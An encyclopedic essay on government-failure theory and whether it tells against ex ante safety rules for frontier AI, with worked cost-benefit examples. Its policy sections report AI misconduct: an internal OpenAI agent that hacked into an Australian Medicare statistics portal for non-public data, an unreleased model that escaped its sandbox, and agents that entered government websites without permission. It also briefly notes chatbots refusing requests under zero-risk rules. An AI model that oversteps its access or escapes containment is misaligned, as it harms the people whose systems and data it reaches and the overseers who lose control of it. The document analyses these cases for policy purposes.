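# Government failure as an argument against AI safety regulation

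## What is government failure?

Government failure is a term in economics for public action that falls short of the standards of efficiency or fairness by which people judged a market to have failed. Economists developed the idea mostly from the 1960s on, as a counterpart to the older theory of market failure, and critics of regulation have since applied it to trucking, airlines and much else. It now figures in the dispute over safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Advocates of such rules tend to argue that there is a market failure because the companies that build the most capable systems do not bear the full cost of the harm those systems may do, so government should step in before the harm occurs. Critics answer that government intervention can also fail, for reasons as systematic as those behind market failure.

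### Market failure and the case for acting

A market failure occurs when voluntary exchange leads to a worse outcome than was attainable. Prospect's *The failure of market failure* traces the common use of the term to a 1958 article by the economist Francis Bator, who stressed monopoly, externalities and public goods. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. Airlines don't pay people who live near airports for putting up with the noise, so there is more flying than there should be. When the effect is a benefit, as with education, the market supplies too little. A public good, such as national defence, is the extreme case, in which nearly all the benefit goes to people the supplier cannot charge.

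In *A Theory of "Non-Market Failure"*, Charles Wolf (1978), an economist at the American research institute RAND, accepted that the inadequacy of markets is the main reason for public policy. But he argued that this reason is necessary, not sufficient, because government remedies have inadequacies of their own, which must be compared with those of the market. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had made the same point in the nineteenth century, and it is closely related to Harold Demsetz's "nirvana fallacy", the habit of judging a real arrangement against an ideal one. Policy analysts later made this comparison a routine part of their work. *The Failure of Market Failure* describes how they first identify what is wrong with the market and then ask which bureaucratic malfunctions the remedy is likely to cause.

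### Why public remedies misfire

Wolf distinguishes market from nonmarket organizations by where their money comes from. Firms get their money from customers, while nonmarket organizations get theirs from taxes, donations or other sources that don't depend on a sale. By this definition, churches and universities are nonmarket organizations, as government departments are. Several features of public supply follow from this difference in funding.

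The output of public agencies is hard to measure. An environmental agency enforces precautions and a broadcasting regulator grants or refuses licences, but these are at best remote proxies for what the public wanted, which has no unit of measurement. National accounts therefore value public output at the cost of its inputs, which leaves its worth unknown. Quality is equally hard to measure because there are no customers to leave when it drops. An agency that licensed AI models would find it much harder to count the accidents its licences had prevented than to count the licences themselves.

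Legislation also tends to make an agency the only supplier in its field, so there is no rival to compare it with. The agency has no profit-and-loss account either. A firm that wastes money for long enough goes bankrupt, but Wolf found no reliable mechanism for ending a public activity that does not work.

Wolf also traced government failure to the demand for public action. He thought that the media, environmental groups and consumer organisations had made people far more aware of what markets do badly. Politicians gain much more from publicising problems and legislating solutions than from carrying the solutions out. They also discount the future more heavily than society does, and it can take years to find out whether a practical remedy exists, so governments adopt programmes too early. Wolf's examples are the "model cities" programme of the 1960s and the American decision in the early 1970s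 to steer medical research towards cancer. Brian Dollery's *Perspectives on Wolf's Theory of Nonmarket Failure* (1994) summarises a further pressure from Wolf's later work. When a programme benefits one group but everybody shares the cost, that group has good reason to lobby for it and nobody else has much reason to resist.

Out of these conditions Wolf derives four kinds of failure.

He calls the first kind internalities. An agency cannot use profit to decide whom to promote or which office gets more money, so it needs other standards, and these can turn into private goals that displace the public purpose. The commonest is a larger budget. During fiscal year 1972 the US Chief of Naval Operations warned subordinate commands that the year's spending targets had gone up by more than $400 million, and that any shortfall might cost the Navy money under the next year's ceiling. Wolf reads this,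 surely correctly, as an order to spend fast. Other bodies prize other things: he thought the Air Force too fond of new technology and the schools too hostile to it. The political scientist Ole Berg (1985), in *Public Deficiencies*, makes the fair point that an internal standard does harm only when it conflicts with the agency's public goals, and often it does not. (Behavioural economists use "internality" for something unrelated, a cost that people's choices impose on their own later selves, such as a smoker's future illness.)

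The next kind of failure is redundant and rising costs. Agencies tend to produce at a higher cost than the available technology requires, and without competitors that cost rises over time. Wolf quotes a departing director of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, who complained that 80 percent of its budget went on a central bureaucracy in Rome, 11 percent on publications that no one read, and the rest on meetings and largely needless travel. This is a single complaint, and Wolf concedes that the details may be extreme. He also cites a few studies of fire protection and refuse collection in which private suppliers seemed to be cheaper. Berg doubts that redundant cost is a separate kind of failure, since it is a symptom of inefficiency, whatever the cause. Wolf partly concedes this when he lists internalities among its sources.

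A derived externality is a side effect of public action that the responsible agency does not take into account. The US Environmental Protection Agency set noise standards for aircraft to address a textbook externality, but it did not foresee the friction they would cause with the French and British governments over their supersonic airliner, Concorde. Wolf attributes such effects to large organisations, blunt policy instruments and short political horizons. Derived externalities can also be beneficial. A Dutch sea barrier at Veere destroyed mussel and oyster beds but also led to trout farming.

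Finally, public programmes can create distributional inequity. They spread power unevenly by giving some people authority over others, just as markets spread income and wealth unevenly. Wolf's examples include officials who hand import licences to relatives and friends. He still presumes that progressive taxes and welfare spending relieve more inequity than they create.

### A worked case

Wolf states the argument in a form that permits some arithmetic. With a pure public good everyone consumes the same unit, so the worth of that unit is the sum of what it is worth to each person. The best level of output is the one at which

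MC = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ

where MC is the cost of producing one more unit and each v is one person's valuation of it. Below that level another unit is worth more than it costs, and above it, less. Internalities enter on the cost side:

MC + (i₁ + i₂ + …) = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ

Each i is the cost that one of the agency's private goals adds to each unit. Even an agency that follows the rule faithfully will stop too soon, because these added costs make every unit look more expensive than it needs to be.

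Some invented numbers help. Suppose that people's valuations of the q-th unit add up to 100 − q, and that the true marginal cost is 40. The two are equal at 60 units, and the net gain is the triangle between the lines, ½ × 60 × 60 = 1,800. Now let internalities raise the marginal cost to 60. Output falls to 40 units and the gain to ½ × 40 × 40 = 800. (This treats the extra cost as pure waste. If some of it reaches the staff as higher pay, that part is a transfer and the loss to society is smaller.)

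Suppose the agency also wants a bigger budget and expands to 80 units. The benefits are 4,800 and the cost is 80 × 60 = 4,800, so the gain is zero. Wolf cites the economist William Niskanen, who showed in 1971 how budget-seeking pushes output above the efficient level. Internalities can therefore distort output in either direction, lowering it through higher costs or raising it through the pursuit of size.

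The case against the agency depends on what would happen without it. If nobody else would supply the good, the market's gain is zero, and an agency that delivers 800 is well worth having despite its waste. But private buyers may pay for some of the good.

| Arrangement | Marginal cost | Output | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 40 | 60 | 1,800 |
| Agency with inflated costs | 60 | 40 | 800 |
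| Same agency, expanded | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| Market that supplies nothing | – | 0 | 0 |
| Market that supplies 10 units | 40 | 10 | 550 |
| Market that supplies 20 units | 40 | 20 | 1,000 |

The wasteful agency does better than the market if the market would supply fewer than about 15 units on its own, and worse if it would supply more. Both fall well short of the ideal, so showing that one of them does is not enough to establish which is better.

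In this sense, Wolf calls the question of which failure is larger "in general, indeterminate". He adds that his theory, like the theory of market failure, gives the direction of an error far more readily than its size. Nine years later, in *Market and Non-Market Failures*, Wolf (1987) concluded that markets generally do better than governments on efficiency, though he stressed that every actual system mixes the two. The algebra cannot establish that advantage without measurements.

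### The costs of deciding together

Wolf's agency goes wrong because of what its staff want. An older argument that doesn't rely on this assumption comes from public choice, the study of politics that assumes voters, politicians and officials respond to incentives as people in markets do. One of the field's founding works is *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who later applied their approach to pollution controls.

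In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock imagine a person choosing a constitution and deciding which activities to hand over to government. Other people's actions impose external costs on this person, and reaching joint decisions costs time and effort. A rational person would try to minimise the sum of these two costs, comparing three ways of organising each activity: everyone acts alone, people make voluntary agreements, or government decides.

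The colour of a person's car affects everyone who has to look at it, but hardly anyone would want a committee deciding what colour their car can be. Collective decisions make more sense for traffic lights, because drivers could never negotiate each one among themselves and a badly placed light does little harm to anyone. Zoning falls in between. In an established neighbourhood, any owner can hold out for a better deal, so collective rules may be the least burdensome option. On undeveloped land, one company can buy the whole site and take the spillovers into account when planning it.

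From such cases, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that an externality is neither necessary nor sufficient for collective action. The car example shows why it is not sufficient. It is not necessary because people might remove a spillover by private contract, such as by hiring their own police, and still find a public force cheaper. Their claim goes further than Wolf's, though by less than it seems, because his "market inadequacy" covers more than externalities.

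Government also creates external costs, because it can bind people who voted against it. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock compare a factory chimney that soils a neighbour's washing with a tax that an unwilling citizen pays for services in another district. Both costs come from other people's decisions. The size of the second depends on the voting rule. If any resident could order road repairs at the town's expense, each would weigh the full benefit against only a small share of the bill, and the town would spend far too much on roads. This danger shrinks as more people have to agree, and disappears under unanimity. But bargaining costs rise as more people have to agree, and they rise steeply near unanimity, where every voter can withhold consent to extract concessions from the rest. If N is the number who must agree, C(N) the expected external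 cost and D(N) the cost of deciding, the best rule minimises C(N) + D(N). Someone whose property could be taken away by a decision will want a rule close to unanimity.

All these costs are expectations in one individual's mind, and the scheme gives no way to measure them. Buchanan and Tullock admit that they have done little more than tell people to choose the arrangement they expect to be most efficient. The book does establish that the costs of collective action belong in the calculation from the start, even when everyone in government is honest and competent.

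### Where Wolf parts from public choice and from Stigler

Wolf thought that public choice explained only part of government failure, and Dollery lists three differences between his theory and public choice. Wolf believed that public choice theorists neglected some of the institutional features behind nonmarket failure. He also thought they ignored inertia, tradition and standard operating routines, which in his account can keep an agency doing something useless even when nobody gains from it. Finally, he wanted a theory that also covered charities and universities.

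He disagrees more sharply with George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. An industry can use the state's power to coerce to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Stigler thought that control over entry was often worth more than cash, because new firms would soon want a share of any subsidy. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

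In the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Stigler expected railways to press hardest for tight limits where rail hauls were short, since trucks competed best over short distances. He tested whether the limits were related to the length of rail hauls, the number of trucks on farms and the quality of the roads. For four-wheel trucks, all three were related to the limits in the way he expected and together explained about half the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks they explained only a quarter. But a legislature that only wanted to protect its highways would also consider road quality, so the result fits mixed motives at least as well as pure industry control. The payload rules in Texas and Louisiana are harder to explain by innocent motives. Both states allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if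 it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

Wolf's theory can explain much of this, since an outside group's benefit becomes another of the agency's private goals, and so another internality. But he thinks Stigler is wrong about how agencies begin. Interest groups often take over an agency once it is running, but governments rarely set one up without a case that appeals to market failure or fairness. Proof that an agency's founders meant well would therefore count against Stigler's theory but not Wolf's. Later readers have also narrowed Stigler's claim. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that regulation is sometimes worse than the problem it is meant to fix, but denies that it always is.

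### Le Grand's objections

Julian Le Grand (1991) was probably the most searching critic of Wolf's scheme. In *The theory of government failure*, he sorted failures by whether government provides a service, subsidises it or regulates it, because each activity goes wrong in its own way. This correction is useful in a debate about safety rules because many of Wolf's examples concern bodies that run something, such as a navy or a postal service, while a regulator mostly tells other people how to run things.

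Dollery reports Le Grand's objections to each of Wolf's categories. Wolf traced redundant costs to the disconnect between an agency's spending and the source of its revenue. Le Grand replied that public water and power companies charge their customers and are often inefficient anyway. Dollery answers that Wolf's definition of a nonmarket body may exclude such utilities, but concedes that Wolf is unclear about this and often includes them.

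Le Grand observed that large private companies have internalities too, because the managers who run a corporation have different goals from the shareholders who own it. The environment in which an organisation works therefore matters more than who owns it. Dollery offers no real rebuttal. Wolf had anticipated the objection in 1978, arguing that competition between firms, and between managers who want promotion, keeps internalities smaller in private companies. That is plausible where competition is strong, but the argument is weaker for an industry with a handful of large firms.

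Le Grand also saw no prior reason to expect more unwanted side effects from government than from private firms, in which case derived externalities are just externalities. Dollery replies that a market externality is a side effect for which the producer does not pay or cannot charge, whether or not anyone foresaw it, while a derived externality is one that the agency failed to notice. He also warns that the word "externality" becomes useless if it covers every unintended consequence. These replies show that the two concepts differ, but they do not answer Le Grand's point, because they do not show that governments cause more side effects than firms do. Le Grand regarded the extent of government failure as a matter for evidence.

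In a 1989 review of Wolf's book on the subject, the economist Oliver Williamson raised a related difficulty. Governments often take on a task because its results are hard to measure. If a private firm would find them equally hard to measure, the problem comes with the task, and what matters is whether the government or the firm copes with it better. Dollery replies that Wolf meant to hold markets and governments to the same standard, and never promised to compare them under the same conditions. That seems right as a reading of Wolf, but it doesn't answer which of the two copes better.

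## Does market failure justify AI safety rules before harm occurs?

Advocates of AI safety legislation want ex ante rules, which require companies to meet conditions such as tests, audits or licences before any harm occurs. The rules would apply mainly to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Advocates argue that, besides the externality, competition discourages care because a cautious company falls behind its rivals. They say lawsuits would not solve either problem, since the worst disasters would cost more than any company could pay.

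### Harm to outsiders and the pressure to race

In June 2026 an internal AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was researching medical spending when it hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs, but OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The prime minister was still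 angry about the delay, as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

The breach seems to have done little damage, so it isn't evidence that AI companies can do more harm than they could pay for. It is better evidence that victims may not know they have been harmed, in which case they can't sue. Services Australia had no part in the agent's task, and 83 days passed before OpenAI told the agency what had happened.

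The documents also reflect badly on the government. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. A regulator that expected such reports would presumably read them sooner, but no such agency exists yet, so this is untested.

The argument about competition is that a company that holds a model back for more tests may lose customers to one that does not. Each company may therefore want all of them to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a commercial "race to the bottom" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on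 rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement might be difficult.

Competition can also encourage safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had swayed them. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. We have only his word for this. He also doesn't think competition is enough, because a single company that doesn't adopt such practices could endanger the public however careful the others are.

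### Liability as the alternative

The main alternative to an ex ante rule is ex post liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. If courts made AI companies pay for all the harm they caused, the companies would have good reason to take care, and no agency would need to tell them how. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell examined when this works by comparing the two approaches on four factors, two of which generally favour liability and two regulation.

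Companies usually know more than a regulator about the risks and benefits of what they do, and liability lets them choose their own precautions. Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator must also supervise companies that never harm anybody. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so it has too little reason to guard against harm that exceeds its assets. It may also escape a lawsuit if the victims are scattered, the harm takes years to appear, or nobody can prove who caused it.

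A company with limited assets may skip a precaution that is worthwhile for society. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, that its probability is 0.1 percent, and that a precaution would cut this probability by a tenth. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society on average. But a company with assets of $500 billion can lose no more than that, so the precaution is worth only $50 million to the company. If it costs $200 million, the company will skip it, even if the courts work perfectly. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

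Shavell concluded that neither liability nor regulation is better in every case and that society should often use both. That seems right for AI too. When a chatbot gives bad advice or botches a transaction, the victim can sue and the company can afford to pay, but that isn't true of an engineered pandemic. The factor that still counts against regulation, even for catastrophes, is regulators' limited knowledge of the risks, and critics of AI rules concentrate on it.

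### What Amodei proposed

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and suggested regulating them along the lines of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, subject to safeguards against political favouritism. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly. A confidential draft of Anthropic's proposals set the threshold for blocking a model at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked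 only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

A test before release would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had not released the agent. The duty to report incidents might have led to earlier disclosure. Amodei's November proposals come closer to covering such a case. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and that the government could stop internal use as well as release. Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. Companies would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the wait at 60 to 90 days. Amodei also wants legislation to moderate the pace of progress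 across the industry.

Amodei concedes to critics that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs, and he thinks a detailed AI law written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have missed the real dangers while adding paperwork. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how serious a threat frontier AI poses to cybersecurity.

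His comparison with drugs is awkward, though, because later in the June essay he complains that new drugs take seven to eight years to get through regulation, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work and many are unsafe. He warns that AI will jam this system unless governments reform it. He justifies treating AI differently by saying that it brings new dangers that emerge very quickly, while the fields it speeds up mostly face rules designed for a slower age. This position is coherent, but it depends on the new AI regulator not becoming the kind of agency he wants to reform.

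Aviation is also an imperfect model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable. But OpenAI admits that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

### The nirvana objection

The arguments so far show at most that companies will take too little care. Concluding from this alone that AI safety rules are justified would commit Harold Demsetz's nirvana fallacy. In a 1969 article, Demsetz criticised the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private companies invest too little in research because it is risky, and that government or some other body outside the profit system should therefore finance it. Demsetz found three fallacies in Arrow's reasoning, and Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana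 AI Governance*, finds the same three in proposals for AI rules.

Demsetz used the phrase "the grass is always greener" for the fallacy of assuming that government will do better wherever markets fall short. For example, nobody can tell whether public funding of research would work better than private funding by studying private funding alone. Zhang thinks advocates of AI licences and audits make this mistake when they describe the failings of AI companies at length but don't explain why government would do better, given that it has less technical expertise and reacts more slowly.

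The "free lunch" fallacy is to ignore a remedy's downsides. Arrow regretted the absence of a market for trading certain risks. Demsetz replied that such a market might cost more to run than it was worth, which would explain why nobody had set one up. Zhang's example is China's 2023 rules for generative AI. In Zhang's reading, they set a zero-risk standard and so lead chatbots to refuse users' requests.

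The fallacy that "people could be different" is to treat normal human behaviour as a defect in the system. Insured people take less care, which Arrow saw as a special obstacle to full insurance. Demsetz saw it as a cost like any other and thought some risks might not be worth insuring. Zhang sees the same fallacy in proposals to make language models legally responsible for telling the truth, because they compare the models with an imaginary world in which people never speak carelessly.

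Only the "greener grass" charge does much to weaken the case for frontier safety rules. Zhang's examples of the other two charges mostly concern false statements and unexplained decisions, which societies have always had to live with, but a new biological weapon would be harder to tolerate. Zhang is also careful to criticise the reasoning behind AI proposals without rejecting any particular proposal.

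But the essay is open to a similar charge. Zhang expects that AI companies under enough market pressure will make their systems safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously", but offers much less evidence for this than a sceptic of government should want. Rejecting regulation because agencies are imperfect commits the nirvana fallacy in reverse. Zhang adds that self-regulation works best when users can see the improvement. Users notice when a chatbot gives them bad answers, but they could not see what OpenAI's internal agent was doing in June.

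### A break-even test

*Rules for Robots*, by the economist James Broughel, sets out a procedure for comparing regulation with its alternatives. It was published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. Broughel drew on a 1993 executive order and a 2003 guide from the White House budget office that tell federal agencies how to justify new rules. The regulator first has to show that a systemic market failure exists and what causes it. It then defines a measurable outcome and lists the alternatives, including doing nothing, relying on existing law and leaving the matter to industry bodies. Finally, it ranks the alternatives.

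Broughel wrote this before the incidents of 2026, when he could fairly complain that most proposals had little evidence behind them. Advocates can now make a stronger case on the first step. The third step is still a problem for them, because the Medicare breach on its own supports a duty to report incidents, which is far cheaper than a licensing system.

For the ranking, Broughel recommends comparing costs with benefits, and also comparing the risks that a rule reduces with the risks it creates. A simple test combines the two. A rule is worth having if

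r × p × H > C

where p is the probability of a disaster without the rule, H is the harm it would do, and r is the share of the risk that the rule removes. C is the cost of the rule, including compliance, delay and side effects. If the rule makes a disaster more likely, r is negative.

The table assumes the $10 trillion disaster from earlier and a rule that costs $2 billion. In the last row, the rule has a 60 percent chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40 percent chance of raising it by a tenth, so on average it cuts the risk by 2 percent.

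| Probability of disaster | Effect of the rule on the risk | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% lower | $1 billion | –$1 billion |
| 1% | 10% lower | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| 1% | 10% higher | –$10 billion | –$12 billion |
| 1% | Uncertain, 2% lower on average | $2 billion | 0 |

The conclusion changes between the first two rows because of a probability that nobody can measure. The size of the disaster matters just as much. If the harm is $1 billion, the threshold in Anthropic's draft, cutting a 1 percent risk by a tenth is worth $1 million, which would pay for very little testing. An expensive rule would have to prevent much larger disasters to justify its cost.

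Broughel observes that when human survival is at stake, almost any sacrifice can seem justified if it slightly reduces the risk. This holds only if the rule does reduce the risk, and high stakes are an equally strong reason to reject a rule that increases it. His example is a pause that holds back well-meaning developers and gives malicious ones an advantage. Amodei's answer is to combine domestic rules with export controls on chips and tighter security, so that China can't catch up in the meantime. That might work, but the domestic rules would then be safe only if another public programme succeeded.

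Broughel goes too far when he concludes that the default should be resilience, meaning reliance on markets and the wealth they create to cope with harm. He bases this partly on a count of eight scenarios, in which resilience does better in four and prevention is never clearly better. But the count includes scenarios in which advanced AI turns out to be harmless, and it gives these as much weight as a catastrophe. He also accepts that society may get only one chance with an existential risk, and wealth can't help anyone recover from a disaster that nobody survives.

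### What regulators and courts can know

The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson doubts that lawmakers can ever know enough to supply the numbers this test needs. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) builds on Friedrich Hayek's argument that much of the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people and often doesn't exist until they have to make a choice. To regulate self-driving cars well, a legislature would need to understand the sensors and software, local roads and weather, and how much risk each person will accept for convenience. Dickinson points out that scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, even after a century of interest in the question. By this reasoning, a law about generative AI is likely to make a guess legally binding.

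This argument is persuasive against many of the laws Dickinson discusses, such as bans on deceptive political videos, where a legislature has to weigh deception against satire. It is weaker against a narrow safety test. Whether a model can help to build a biological weapon is a scientific question, and the answer does not depend on the tastes of millions of people. Dickinson concedes that someone could in principle collect the scientific knowledge, though he warns that lawmakers who acquire it from the industry risk capture. Hayek's problem still applies in full to deciding what to do with a dangerous but useful model.

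Dickinson would rely on the common law, the general principles of negligence, fraud and contract that judges apply case by case. But courts are public institutions too, and a judge deciding whether an AI company took reasonable care needs much of the technical knowledge that a regulator does. The judge has the advantage of knowing what happened, but by then somebody has already suffered the harm. Waiting for harm is a reasonable way to learn about faulty products, but not about catastrophes that can't be undone.

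A more practical difficulty is that rules for AI quickly become outdated. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball, who doubts that traditional regulation can adapt fast enough, expects an expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. A threshold that covers only the leading companies today would therefore soon cover small ones that may be unable to comply. Many early thresholds would also not have covered "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability in a later stage of training. And companies update their models almost weekly, which makes it hard to say exactly what a regulator has approved.

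Amodei's June proposal, which uses a threshold of computing power, is open to all of these criticisms. Ball would rather regulate the company than the model, and the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in November fit that advice much better. Ball does accept some frontier rules. He thinks free societies have a legitimate interest in preventing catastrophic misuse, and he proposes private certifiers under government oversight.

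### Self-regulation as practised

Critics who want advocates to judge government by how it actually behaves must judge self-regulation the same way. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed test environment. OpenAI paused again in September, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the second pause in three months. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the September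 pause had ended on 1 October.

These were costly decisions for a company with strong rivals, and they are evidence that companies can be cautious despite competition. But both pauses came after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI itself decided when its new safeguards were good enough to resume. OpenAI does not seem to consider this approach sufficient either. VandeHei and Allen reported that by late November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were arguing for limits that would bind all the leading companies and require each to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold of capability.

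Anthropic acted without an incident to prompt it. It postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and it now waits 14 days after training a model before letting that model do research on future ones. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei suggests legally requiring of everyone.

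## Would an AI regulator be captured, and can design prevent it?

The leading AI companies now ask for rules that would bind them, which makes critics suspicious. Regulatory capture means steering regulation away from the public's interests and towards those of a particular group, often the regulated firms. Stigler thought industries usually wanted regulation for their own benefit, but he was thinking of subsidies and barriers to new rivals. It is less obvious why a company would want a safety rule that costs it money. The best-known explanation comes from pollution control.

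### Why polluters might like pollution limits

In 1975 Buchanan and Tullock argued that governments usually limit pollution directly, though most economists would rather tax it, because polluters prefer limits, which can even make them richer. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997), in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, explain how this works in an industry of identical firms that can pollute less only by producing less. Competition pushes the price down to average cost, so no firm earns more than a normal return. A limit on each firm's output then makes the product scarcer and raises its price. Unless the limit is very severe, the new price is above average cost and the firms keep the difference. A tax can cut output by the same amount, but firms then have to pay for the pollution they still cause.

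In a hypothetical industry of 100 firms, it costs a firm 50 + ½q² dollars to make q units. A firm's average cost is lowest when it makes 10 units, at $10 per unit. If the industry makes Q units in total, customers will pay 30 − Q/50 dollars for each.

| Rule | Price | Output per firm | Paid to government per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit of 8 units, free of charge | $14 | 8 | 0 | $30 |
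| Tax of $6 a unit | $14 | 8 | $48 | –$18 |
| Limit of 8 units, permits sold at auction | $14 | 8 | $48 | –$18 |

The free limit raises each firm's profit from zero to $30, at the expense of customers. Under the tax, each firm produces the same 8 units but loses $18, and some firms will have to close.

The extra profit lasts only if something keeps other firms out. If newcomers could enter freely, each with its own limit of 8 units, they would keep arriving until the price fell to $10.25 and the industry was making about 988 units, almost as many as before the rule. Existing firms therefore want barriers against newcomers, and so does a government that wants less pollution.

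The last row of the table illustrates an objection Yohe made in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*. He pointed out that Buchanan and Tullock's limit was not economically equivalent to their tax, and that firms kept the difference. In the example, each firm makes $30 under the limit and loses $18 under the tax, and the $48 difference is the tax it pays. Polluters gain from the limit because they get permits for those 8 units free. If the government auctioned the permits, firms would bid $6 for each and lose $18, as they do under the tax.

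Yohe also mentioned work showing that limits can be the better policy when regulators are uncertain. If harm rises steeply beyond some point, a tax set too low may let pollution past that point, while a limit will not. Kaplow and Shavell, in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, replied that one well-known version of this argument holds only if the tax rate is fixed, because a tax could rise with the harm. That answer works well for smoke, but applying it to AI would require someone to put a price on each model's chance of causing a catastrophe, so there are reasonable grounds to prefer a direct requirement.

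Main and Baird (1976), in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, found a mistake in the 1975 article's discussion of consumers. Buchanan and Tullock thought some consumers might prefer equal quotas to a tax, but none would if the government returned the full value of the tax in public services. This correction does not affect the argument about firms. The weaker point of that argument is its assumption that firms get the policy they want. Hahn (1990), in *The political economy of environmental regulation*, gives Buchanan and Tullock's reason for assuming this, which is that industry is likely to be better organised than consumers.

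There is little evidence that such rules enrich firms. Keohane and colleagues describe a 1982 study which found that American limits on cotton dust raised cotton producers' share prices, but a more comprehensive study four years later reached the opposite conclusion. The Cato Institute's *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation* found that environmental rules had reduced the number of plants and raised their average size in industries with major clean-up problems. This suggests that compliance was hardest for small plants, but not that large plants earned more.

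### From pollution limits to AI licences

Once an AI model passes a safety test, its developer can serve as many customers as it likes, so a testing rule does not create scarcity the way a pollution limit does. It mainly adds a fixed cost of compliance. Suppose that tests and audits cost $50 million a year. That is a quarter of one percent of sales for a company that sells $20 billion, but half of sales for one that sells $100 million. The large company still loses $50 million, so it gains only if the rule keeps out rivals who would have cost it more than that.

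A rule that adds $50 million in costs seems unlikely to deter a company from competing at the frontier, where it already has to spend billions of dollars on computing. The danger is greater if the rule reaches smaller companies, as rules with fixed thresholds tend to do when computing gets cheaper.

A rule's requirements can also favour some companies over others. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Ball notes that these developers often can't monitor how people use their models, and that users with the weights can remove the safeguards. Requiring developers to monitor use or keep safeguards in place would therefore hurt open developers far more than any fee, and would help companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that keep their best models closed. But the requirement would also address a real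 danger, because models without safeguards are easier to misuse. Writing in 2025, Ball thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably still outweighed the additional risk, but that this could change.

### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he thought was damaging start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, on the dangers of AI. Amodei answered that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. In November 2026 Sacks called Amodei's new proposals regulatory capture too.

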